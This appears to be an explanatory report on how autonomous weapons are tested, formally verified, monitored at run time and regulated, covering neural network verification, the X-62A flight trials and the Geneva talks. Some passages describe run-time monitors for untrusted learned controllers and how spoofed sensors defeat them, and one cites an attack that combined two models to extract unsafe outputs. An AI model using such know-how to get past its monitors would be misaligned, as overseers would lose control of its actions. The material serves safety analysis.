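One of the paper's scenarios shows how the first assumption fails. A system that assigns military units proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the main force's screening unit an hour before that force attacks. A tester who sorts outputs by type would class both as "unit reassignment" and might check only the harmless one.

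The 3/*n* formula depends on the fourth assumption. If errors in successive steps or runs are correlated, the calculated uncertainty will be too small, as with the repeatedly filmed vehicles. Richard and colleagues also cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On the seventh assumption, they cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models that had each complied less than 3 percent of the time alone. Because the attack was deliberate, the experiment does not show how often agents in a military staff system would fail by accident.

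The researchers acknowledge that most of their argument is inferred from the properties of these systems, none of which they tested. They also exclude rule-based systems and conventional machine learning, so the paper does not undermine tests of the Harpy or of a frozen tank classifier. But one attack can use both kinds of software. If an agentic planner sets the search area and a simple drone searches it, 3,000 trials of the drone without a failure provide no evidence about whether the planner will send it over a refugee camp.

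Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims, for example that a system is reliable in one defined role or that its results vary within a measured range. To do so, testers must judge the whole sequence of steps, since a system can take an unsafe action and still reach an acceptable final answer. Where evidence is missing, someone should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and the approval should lapse under stated conditions. The proposal also suits weapons with simpler software, because their test results go out of date too.

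### The case for faster fielding

An army under attack may lose soldiers every day that testers spend collecting clean trials. By the time they finish, the enemy may have changed its vehicles and its jamming, so a slow test can produce precise figures about conditions that no longer exist. Combat also presents situations that no test range can reproduce. The Department of Defense accepts part of this argument against lengthy testing. It warns that burdensome or outdated test procedures can delay useful systems. It also expects testing to continue after delivery, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare.

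Combat is a poor source of data on false engagements. A one-way drone destroys its own camera, and if the link has failed, nobody may learn what it hit. Even with a list of wrong attacks, an army would not know how many civilian vehicles, such as buses, its drones had passed without attacking, and it needs that number to calculate an error rate. Errors in combat can also kill the people in those vehicles, whereas testers can use empty ones.

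Armed forces could remove some delays without giving up evidence, because those delays are unrelated to the number of trials. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from an American defense think tank, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that each project doesn't have to build its own. It also recommends revising test safety policies, because the risk to human life differs when a vehicle has no crew. A range that can accept losing cheap drones in crashes can run more trials in a month. Neither change would make up for a shortage of testers or realistic targets.

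Armed forces could also introduce a weapon in stages, starting where there are few civilians. Using it first against warships on the open sea would give crews experience and expose many mechanical faults at little risk to bystanders. But those engagements would not count toward the 3,000 error-free trials among buses and delivery vans that the army would need before using the weapon in a town.

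## Formal verification and limits enforced during the mission

Testers can try only some of the situations a weapon might encounter. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, including untested ones, which is why the Pentagon's guidebook recommends proofs as a supplement to testing. But engineers can prove a property only if they can define it in terms of the software's inputs.

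### What a proof about a neural network covers

For image classifiers, the property is usually local robustness. Engineers choose an image *x* and a small distance ε, then try to prove that the network gives the same label to every image in which no pixel value differs from *x* by more than ε:

for every *x*′, if |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*, then label(*x*′) = label(*x*).

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can move up or down by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ possible images. No test program could try them all, so verification software calculates with ranges of values instead.

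A toy network shows the method. Its only input is a brightness *x* between 0.4 and 0.6. Its two nodes, *h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* − 1) and *h*₂ = max(0, 1 − *x*), each output zero if their sum is negative. The score for "truck" exceeds the score for "tank" by *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.45. Over the range of *x*, *h*₁ is between 0 and 0.2 and *h*₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the lead is at least −0.05. This bound is too loose to prove that "truck" always scores higher, because it combines the lowest *h*₁ with the lowest *h*₂, and no single brightness produces both. The software therefore splits the range at 0.5. Up to 0.5, *h*₁ is zero and *h*₂ is at least 0.5, so the lead is at least 0.05. Above 0.5, *h*₁ + *h*₂ simplifies to *x*, so the lead is again at least 0.05. This proves that "truck" scores higher at every brightness in the range.

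Each ReLU node in a neural network can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying such networks is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Their algorithm splits a node into separate cases only when it has to, and in practice it could ignore many nodes.

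Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network has 300 such nodes, takes the speed and course of the aircraft and an intruder as inputs, and advises either keeping course or turning. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved local robustness around certain inputs. Earlier specialized tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

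### The scale of verification in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams submitted tools, compared with eight the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning tool settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (inputs that break the property). The largest network had 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

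The 94 percent figure does not apply to arbitrary networks, because the people who submitted the problems also chose their size and time limits. Results for networks trained to be provable are more informative. The table shows three such results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two standard collections of small photographs.

| Pictures | Largest change to a pixel value | Labeled correctly | Labeled correctly and proved stable |
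|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 in 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 in 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 in 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

A person would hardly notice a change of 8 in 255 to a picture's pixel values, yet the network trained to withstand such changes mislabels more than 40 percent of unaltered pictures. Some labels may stay the same under these changes even though the software could not prove it. For another CIFAR-10 network, the software had neither proved nor disproved that the label would stay the same for 14 percent of the pictures after running for 1,000 seconds on each.

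Verification tools can also have bugs. The organizers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The second-placed tool, which its developers built in two months mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had none. The organizers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that other software can check. Rounding causes another small gap, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but a drone's chip rounds its results. The chip may give an answer that the proof excluded when an input is very close to the boundary between two labels.

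### Stable labels can still be wrong

The condition "the intruder is far away" is easy to state for ACAS Xu because distance is one of the network's inputs. A camera supplies only pixel values, and nobody has a formula that defines a tank in terms of them.

Local robustness avoids this problem by comparing the network's labels only with each other. If the network labels a picture of a school bus "tank", a successful proof shows that the network will also label every nearly identical picture "tank". Proofs about 10,000 test pictures cover the next picture the drone takes only if it is within ε of one of them. Even a slight movement of the camera usually changes many pixels by more than ε.

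Some of the competition's problems are closer to real changes in a scene. One set covers the images a camera would record as it moves or turns slightly in a room. The movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimeter, a distance that a drone flying at 20 meters per second covers in half a microsecond. Another set uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. A proof covers every image the second network can generate from the permitted settings, but not slants or smudges it did not learn to generate.

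The problem closest to targeting involves a cut-down version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects. The property holds if at least one box still detects the same object, with a high enough score, after any permitted change to the image. That would help show that a drone will not stop detecting a tank because of camera noise. But the property would still hold if the network also labelled a delivery van in the same picture as a tank, so it does not rule out the kind of error that can lead to false engagements.

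Engineers can state and prove other things about a strike. In the sample requirement for a tank-hunting drone, the warhead weight *w*, the number of earlier shots *n* and the time since launch *t* are numbers the drone already holds. A short program placed between the recognition software and the missile release could apply this rule:

release = request ∧ inside area ∧ *w* ≤ 5 ∧ *n* ≤ 1 ∧ *t* ≤ 120.

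A proof about this program does not need to cover the neural network, because the program blocks a release at 121 minutes whatever the network outputs. To enforce the area limit, the program has to check the predicted point of impact as well as the drone's position, because a drone 100 meters inside the boundary could fire at an object 300 meters ahead and hit outside the area. The rule would still allow a strike on a bus within the permitted area and time.

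### Run-time assurance

The release program is a simple run-time monitor, a component that watches the system in operation and blocks or overrides actions outside set limits. Engineers call the wider arrangement run-time assurance. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a way to use an untrusted controller while a backup controller keeps the system safe. On an armed drone, it could work like this:

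1. The untrusted controller, perhaps a learned policy, proposes an action, such as flying north or releasing a missile.
2. The monitor reads the drone's position, speed, clock and remaining munitions.
3. It predicts what would happen if the drone took the action and the trusted controller then took over.
4. If the drone and its missile would stay within every limit, the monitor lets the action through.
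5. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over, cancels the release and turns the drone back.

The cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the trusted controller, which can both be small, and they can retrain the policy without repeating that work.

The third step is necessary because an aircraft can't stop at a boundary. A jet flying at speed *V* and banked at an angle φ turns in a circle of radius *V*²/(*g* tan φ), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 meters per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km, so a monitor that intervened only when the jet was 1 km from the boundary would act too late. A bank of 75 degrees shortens the radius to 1.1 km but subjects the crew to almost four times normal gravity.

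Miller and colleagues note that existing designs tend to be overly conservative and can, in principle, still let violations through. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, add that a recovery controller is likely to disrupt the mission. For most armed drones, holding fire is an easy fallback. But if a battery under missile attack holds fire, its crew may die, so designers cannot treat holding fire as safe for every weapon.

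### Flight tests on the X-62A

The best-documented military use is on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 the US Air Force modified for research. Since the late 1990s it has carried a system of "safety trips", which, according to The Air Current, monitors more than 200 limits to keep the jet within safe bounds. Engineers left the core of that system unchanged when they upgraded the jet in 2022 to run machine-learning software.

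DefenseScoop (2024) reports that DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program flew learned agents on the jet 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023. In that time the teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The safety trips help explain this pace. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said engineers could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

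The agents then flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, often closing to within 2,000 feet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the results are classified, but the pilots on board never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to the dogfights. That is encouraging, although a pilot has less reason to intervene when automatic limits are also active. The simulations used to train the agents at first had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the developers added one before the live flights.

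Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a newer monitor on the same jet in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, continually predicts the jet's path if it began a level 180-degree turn at that moment. The safety margin *h* is the closest that this path comes to breaking a limit. For a straight boundary, or geofence, the distance part of the margin is

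**n** · (**p** − **q**),

where **p** is the jet's position, **q** is a point on the boundary, and **n** is an arrow of length one pointing into the permitted area. The result is positive inside the area and negative outside. Guardrails converts it into a time to collision, then mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = exp(−β*h*) while *h* is positive.

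β sets how late the software intervenes. If β is 1, the backup maneuver makes up 5 percent of the command at a margin of 3, 37 percent at a margin of 1, and all of it at zero.

In five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Guardrails passed all 14 tests. When the pilot steered at the geofence, for example, the software banked the jet until it flew alongside the boundary. The measured g-force still exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the simplified model assumes. That model treats the jet as a point and leaves out wind. Singletary and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on the model, but cite theoretical work suggesting that such simplifications can still be safe in practice.

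Guardrails supervised a person rather than an AI in these tests. The 2024 paper *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* combines a related monitor with a neural network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. Lockheed Martin's AI has since flown the real jet in missile-evasion tests (The Aviationist, 2026).

These flights offer good evidence that a monitor can keep an aircraft within a set volume of airspace, but almost none about targeting. DARPA (2023) describes the adversaries and weapons in the early flights as simulated, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors or missions other than air-to-air ones. Blending also suits steering better than firing. A pilot can fly a turn halfway between two commands, but a missile can't be partly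 released, so a monitor for weapons has to allow the release or block it.

### When the monitor uses the same sensor

A monitor gets the jet's position only from the aircraft's instruments. On the X-62A, a module made by Lockheed Martin passes the aircraft's data to Guardrails. If false satellite signals caused a drone with a similar design to miscalculate its position, the monitor could approve a weapon release outside the permitted area, even though the proof of the monitor's code would still be correct.

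Suppose the policy requests a forbidden release once in 1,000 decisions and the monitor misses one forbidden request in 100. If the two errors are independent, a forbidden release gets through once in 100,000 decisions. But suppose one in ten of the policy's errors comes from a faulty sensor reading that the monitor also uses, so the monitor misses all of those. The rate becomes 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about one in 9,200, which is about eleven times higher. Improving the monitor's code would hardly help, because most of the remaining failures come from the shared sensor.

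Engineers can give the monitor its own instruments, such as a unit that tracks the drone's movements without outside signals. That unit's error grows during the flight, so the monitor has to keep widening its safety margin. A time limit is easier to protect, because a cheap clock that starts at launch needs no outside signal. If designers take the time from the satellite receiver instead, false signals can change the time as well as the position.

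Target recognition is harder to check. A second network could check whether the object is a tank, but if it uses the same camera and learned from the same pictures, it may repeat the first network's error, such as mistaking a bus for a tank. A heat sensor or radar would make the check more independent, though mud or smoke might affect both that sensor and the camera.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers can sometimes bound how often labels are wrong, even when they can't prove that a particular label is right. Conformal prediction does this by giving a list of plausible labels instead of a single one.

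Suppose engineers set aside 999 labeled pictures that they did not use to train the network. For each picture, they subtract the network's score for the true class from 1, so a high result means the true class got a low score. They take the 950th smallest result, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 is 950. If that value is 0.80, the software lists every class that scores at least 0.20 for a new object. If an object scores 0.93 for armored vehicle, 0.06 for truck and 0.01 for background, the list contains only "armored vehicle." If the scores are 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03, it contains both "armored vehicle" and "truck." A drone programmed to be cautious would fire only if "armored vehicle" were the sole entry.

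The method guarantees that the list will include the true class at least 95 percent of the time, even if the network is badly calibrated. It assumes exchangeability, which means that the new object and the 999 pictures are equally likely to have appeared in any order. Snow, a new camera or an enemy's decoy breaks that assumption, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee also holds only on average across everything the drone encounters. In the district with 2,060 vehicles, an error rate of 5 percent allows 103 wrong lists, which could include the lists for all 50 school buses.

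Engineers can fix that by calibrating on buses alone. If they set the allowed error at α, the list will leave out "bus" for at most a share α of buses, so the drone will attack no more than that share. They need at least 1/α − 1 pictures, or 9,999 for an error rate of one in 10,000. That is fewer than the 30,000 clean trials required for the same rate, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over the sets of pictures the engineers might have collected. With exactly 9,999 pictures, the bus that the network recognized worst sets the cutoff. The list may then include "bus" for most tanks as well, in which case the drone would rarely fire.

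Two of the tools in the 2026 competition use conformal methods to check networks. Ladner and colleagues report that, according to one tool's developers, this approach handles large networks and inputs better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Conformal prediction can't list the correct class for a combine harvester if "combine harvester" is not one of the classes. Developers therefore add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. A common design compares the patterns an object produces inside the network with those from the training pictures, and rejects the object if they differ too much.

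Engineers can control how often such a detector rejects familiar objects. If they set the cutoff distance so that 99 percent of fresh pictures of known vehicles fall within it, the detector will wrongly reject about 1 percent of known vehicles, again provided that conditions stay the same. They can't similarly control how many unfamiliar objects it accepts, because measuring that would require a representative sample of objects nobody anticipated. For example, a detector that catches 90 percent of harvesters in a test may catch far fewer cement mixers.

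The method works only if unfamiliar objects produce unfamiliar patterns inside the network, which they may not. A network that learned to recognize tanks by mud and a boxy outline has discarded most other details, so a muddy harvester may produce nearly the same internal pattern as a tank. The detector can still be worth including, since the drone won't attack the harvesters it does reject. But it can't support a claim such as "the drone will hold fire whenever it meets something new".

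### The arithmetic of operating limits

Operating limits reduce harm without making recognition any better. If a drone has *N* encounters with civilian vehicles, wrongly attacks a share *p* of them and carries *M* munitions, the expected number of false engagements is at most

the smaller of *N* × *p* and *M*.

With 50 bus encounters a day and the 10 percent error rate from Trumbull's example, a 24-hour mission without a cap on munitions would produce 5 false engagements on average. A two-hour mission at the same rates would have about 4.2 encounters and produce about 0.4 false engagements. The table adds a six-hour mission and two caps on munitions. It assumes that buses appear at random and that the weapon uses no munitions on real targets.

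| Mission | No cap | Two munitions | One munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 5 | 1.95 | 0.99 |
| 6 hours | 1.25 | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| 2 hours | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The cap accounts for most of the reduction in the average number of mistakes on the long mission. It hardly changes the average on the short mission, because the drone seldom meets enough buses to make two mistakes.

The main advantage of a cap is that it limits the harm on the worst days, which an average doesn't show. Suppose all 50 encounters on a given day involve the same model of bus, and the software always mistakes one model in ten for a tank. The average is still 5, but nine days in ten have no false engagements and one has 50. A cap of two would limit that day's false engagements to two. The cap works even if nobody knows the error rate, whereas a time limit helps by a known amount only if the user knows how many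 buses will pass.

That number can vary a great deal. If 40 of the day's 50 encounters fall within the two hours when children travel to and from school, a two-hour mission during that time would produce 4 false engagements instead of 0.4. Halving the search area halves the encounters only if traffic is spread evenly, and may not reduce them at all if the remaining half contains the main road.

Commanders can also undo limits by repeating missions. Twelve two-hour missions in a row expose the same buses to the same software for as long as one 24-hour mission, and the expected total is again 5. Ten drones with one munition each can hit ten wrong targets. Short missions reduce the total only if someone uses the pauses to look at what the last drone hit, check the traffic and decide whether to launch another.

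Limits on force work the same way. If a drone carries two munitions with 5 kg warheads, it can't deliver more than 10 kg of warhead, whatever targets its software selects. The user still won't know whether it will fire both at a tank or one at a tank and one at a bus, or whether a single 5 kg warhead is too powerful for the street where it lands.

Time limits and munition caps also barely change the chance that a given strike hits a civilian vehicle. In the district with 2,060 vehicles, 15 of the 24.9 attacks were wrong, or 60 percent. If a drone with enough munitions searched for a twelfth of the time and met a twelfth of each kind of vehicle, it would make about 2.1 attacks, of which 1.25 would be wrong. The share would still be 60 percent. To lower it, the user has to send the drone where there are fewer civilian vehicles for each tank, or the developers have to reduce the recognition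 errors.

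## What law and policy require to be known before use

No treaty sets a maximum share of an autonomous weapon's strikes that may hit civilian vehicles. Governments rely instead on the judgment of the lawyers who review the design, the officials who approve the weapon for service, and the commander who decides whether to activate it on a given day. A hypothetical drone shows what each of them needs to know. Its neural network's weights are frozen, and in trials over open desert 99 of every 100 strikes hit tanks, but nobody can explain why the network selects those vehicles.

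### What a legal review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons. It doesn't have to publish the result, and no outside body checks it.

Reviewers usually first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could direct it at a military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. They assess its normal or expected use, not every conceivable misuse. They can also approve it with conditions.

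Legal reviewers of a rifle need to know little more than its accuracy and the wounds its bullets cause. They don't have to predict whom a soldier will shoot, because the soldier decides that later under the rules on targeting. Part of the targeting decision is built into an autonomous weapon, so its reviewers need evidence about that part too. They need an error rate for each kind of object the weapon is likely to meet, because with only an overall accuracy figure they could approve a weapon that mostly hits civilian vehicles. They also need to know the conditions of the trials that produced those rates, how the weapon behaves when data are missing, and the most force it can use before a person has to approve more.

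Reviewers can read the Harpy's library of radar signatures and ask who else owns those radars, but for the desert drone they have only the trials. Article 36 does not forbid a weapon merely because nobody can explain its choices, but without an explanation the reviewers cannot extend their approval beyond the tested conditions. They could approve the drone for open desert, but they would have no basis for approving it for snow or a town.

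Retraining adds to the difficulty because a review covers only the version that the reviewers saw. The December 2025 draft from the expert group in Geneva, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for states to review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Britain's delegate preferred "material" because it is more familiar in legal reviews, and the chair used that word in his revision of 3 September. Neither word defines which changes require review. Suppose a retrained version of the drone gives a different answer in 6 of 3,000 stored scenes, or 0.2 percent. This small change would be serious if the new version labeled six school buses as tanks, but much less so if it missed six tanks. The reviewers would have to look at the scenes themselves, and do so 26 times a year if developers retrained the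 network every two weeks.

States also disagree about who has to conduct these reviews. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, told the expert group that Article 36 makes them a legal obligation. Turkey is not a party to the protocol, and its delegate said each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of the final evening. Ukraine's delegate took a middle position in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript of the talks. The delegate said some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none, and called reviews an emerging standard of international law.

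The British delegate saw the most value in a provision that encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily. This could help a country with few specialists learn what evidence to demand from a manufacturer. But the December draft allows for national security concerns and commercial limits on proprietary information, so a buyer might learn how another state organizes its reviews without learning the error rates of the drone it wants to buy.

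### The American directive and the Senate bills

The United States is outside the protocol too, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another legal review before fielding. Developers must also show in realistic tests that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get operator input before continuing.

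Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

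The directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement and specifies no error rate. Officials could therefore approve the desert drone for use in the desert if they considered one wrong strike in a hundred acceptable there. The drone would also need an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but an operator can understand the interface without knowing why the network gave a particular truck a high score.

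An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. As with "material", someone has to decide what counts as substantial each time the developers retrain a network.

The directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review, mainly those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and that target objects, not people. The exemption makes sense for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but it also appears to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode. Exempt weapons must still pass the legal review and the tests, so they miss only the check by officials from outside the program. Those officials might have asked whether Patriot's broad criteria suited the war in Iraq.

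The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and the White House ordered it to do so in June, but only Congress can change a statute. In 2026 Senator Adam Schiff proposed one bill in this area, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed another. Unless Congress wrote a test standard into an enacted bill, the Pentagon would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### What survived in the Geneva text

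The expert group's December 2025 draft would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances. States would also have had to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. States were to do this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon could undertake by itself.

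None of those four limits restricts the choice of munition or the number of shots at one target. A drone could stay within all of them and still use its largest warhead every time. The general prohibition would cover that case because it concerns the weapon's effects, but a commander would have to work out how it applies to a particular choice of warhead. The cap on engagements comes closest to limiting force, because it restricts how many times the weapon can strike.

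A draft of 5 June added a requirement that the weapon's functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats this requirement and the prohibition as parts of one rule that puts into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

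The adopted report, dated 4 September, omits the requirement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The organization says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes that weakened the text.

The other provisions fared better on the whole, as far as the public record of the last week shows.

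| Provision in the drafts | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable functions | Removed from the adopted report |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Removed from the adopted report |
| References to design and development | Removed from the adopted report |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Its paragraph was still there on the final evening |
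| Legal reviews | Still there on the final evening |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | In the chair's proposals during the last week |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Missing from those proposals |
| Restriction to military objectives by nature | Missing since July |

The evidence that the ban stayed in the text is indirect but fairly strong. The ban was paragraph 32 of the July draft, and hours before the adoption Turkey's delegate listed that paragraph among those worded as obligations, adding that they only reflect each state's existing duties. Whether the engagement cap was restored is less certain. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked the chair to restore it during the last week. In another United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate argued that the cap gives concrete guidance on the scale of an operation and doesn't merely repeat the other limits. The arithmetic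 of operating limits supports that view, because a cap also bounds the damage on the worst days.

The restriction to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, would also have reduced the risk of hitting objects that are no longer military objectives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus was a lawful target only because of its use, so a weapon that matches its shape can hit it after it has become a civilian object again. A tank usually remains a military objective however long the drone circles, although a drone under this restriction could still mistake a bus for a tank.

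### Predictable functions or understandable effects

Some states objected to the June requirement, and they had some reason to object. Britain's delegate said that the words predictable, explainable and traceable have no distinct legal meaning, though engineers and governments use them widely. "Traceable", for example, usually refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output, not to finding the person responsible for a strike. Several delegations asked what standard the words would set. Australia, France and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" before them. Ukraine's delegate thought the requirement was common sense, because any responsible user would want a weapon to be predictable and reliable.

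The chair's draft still contained such a requirement on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard its terms as agreed legal language, and he had added wording to explain what they meant in this context. The deletion therefore came in the last two days.

The adopted report keeps a weaker requirement. When the chair presented the report to a preparatory committee, he said its safeguards rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances (United Nations transcript). The desert drone would have been hard to reconcile with the June draft, because nobody can explain its choices. It could meet the weaker requirement in the desert, where trials show what it hits. The words "different circumstances" are the demanding part of that requirement,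 if states take them seriously. A user who knows the desert results does not yet understand the drone's effects on a road during the harvest, and the only way to find out may be to test it there.

Dropping the word "explainable" may do less harm than dropping "reliable". A commander about to launch the drone mainly needs to know how often it will be wrong in that place. Explanations are more useful to engineers fixing a fault and to investigators after a strike. But a weapon that nobody can explain needs more evidence of reliability, and the adopted report no longer lists reliability as a condition.

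### The Review Conference and the two-year mandate

The report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the 1980 convention in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection was enough to stop the proposal.

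On 21 November the conference agreed on a two-year process to develop an instrument, but the agreement does not commit anyone to binding rules by 2028. The expert group will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can regulate.

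Supporters of a treaty cite several counts of states, which measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that backed negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. The ICRC points to 163 states that supported a United Nations resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. The larger number is weaker evidence of what states would sign, because a state can vote for a resolution in New York without accepting the mandate proposed in Geneva.

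Austria's delegate had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing, and that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC regretted the November outcome. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts all others. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations, including against soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

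Russia holds that existing law applies in full. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, said these weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines to a binding treaty, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. It sought flexibility over how people exercise judgment. Its delegate described the remaining work in Geneva as largely technical, and said the text should state legal principles accurately and make clear where it goes beyond them.

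States disagree about what existing law requires, which makes the Russian and American position less convincing. Singapore's delegate told the group that the law concerns the effects a user could expect beforehand and does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested limiting the duty to effects that users can "reasonably" anticipate. Israel's delegate said that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it, without supervising it throughout. The ICRC agreed during the same session that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. In its view, people must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, so the listed limits are mandatory. These governments could give a commander with the desert drone different answers on whether to launch it over a given district.

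### When users must judge an attack

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The ICRC wants users to be satisfied, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period of the mission. Read literally, this requires every strike to be right, which would rule out the desert drone even in the desert. With a 1 percent chance of error per strike, the chance that all 20 independent strikes hit tanks is 82 percent, and over 200 strikes it falls to 13 percent. The ICRC probably does not mean this, because it would permit some autonomous weapons and none of them is free of error. A more workable reading is that the user needs good grounds for expecting each possible strike to be lawful, wherever in the area it happens.

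Sari disputes the timing itself in his August article for the Lieber Institute. He divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks:

1. Gather information about the possible target.
2. Assess how reliable the information is.
3. Decide what the target is in law.
4. Confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that meets that description.

Before launching a drone, a user can decide that enemy tanks are lawful targets, build a profile of them and set a confidence threshold. Nobody can yet confirm that a specific object is a tank, because the drone has not found one. Sari points out that the duty to verify targets applies to the specific objects to be attacked, and that military manuals reflect this reading. The American manual, for example, requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target. The drone therefore has to confirm the target after activation.

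Sari also finds a tension in the ICRC's position. The ICRC insists that attackers keep gathering and assessing information during an attack. If the attack begins when the weapon is activated and no person takes part afterward, only the machine can do this. Sari concludes that a rule reserving every legal determination for people would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, a result the ICRC does not support.

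The ICRC could answer that a user doesn't always need to know which object the weapon will hit. If everything in an area that could match the profile is a military objective, the user has in effect judged every possible target beforehand. This reasoning can hold for warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea. For the desert drone, it holds only for what the trials covered, because no one can look up what else its network would match.

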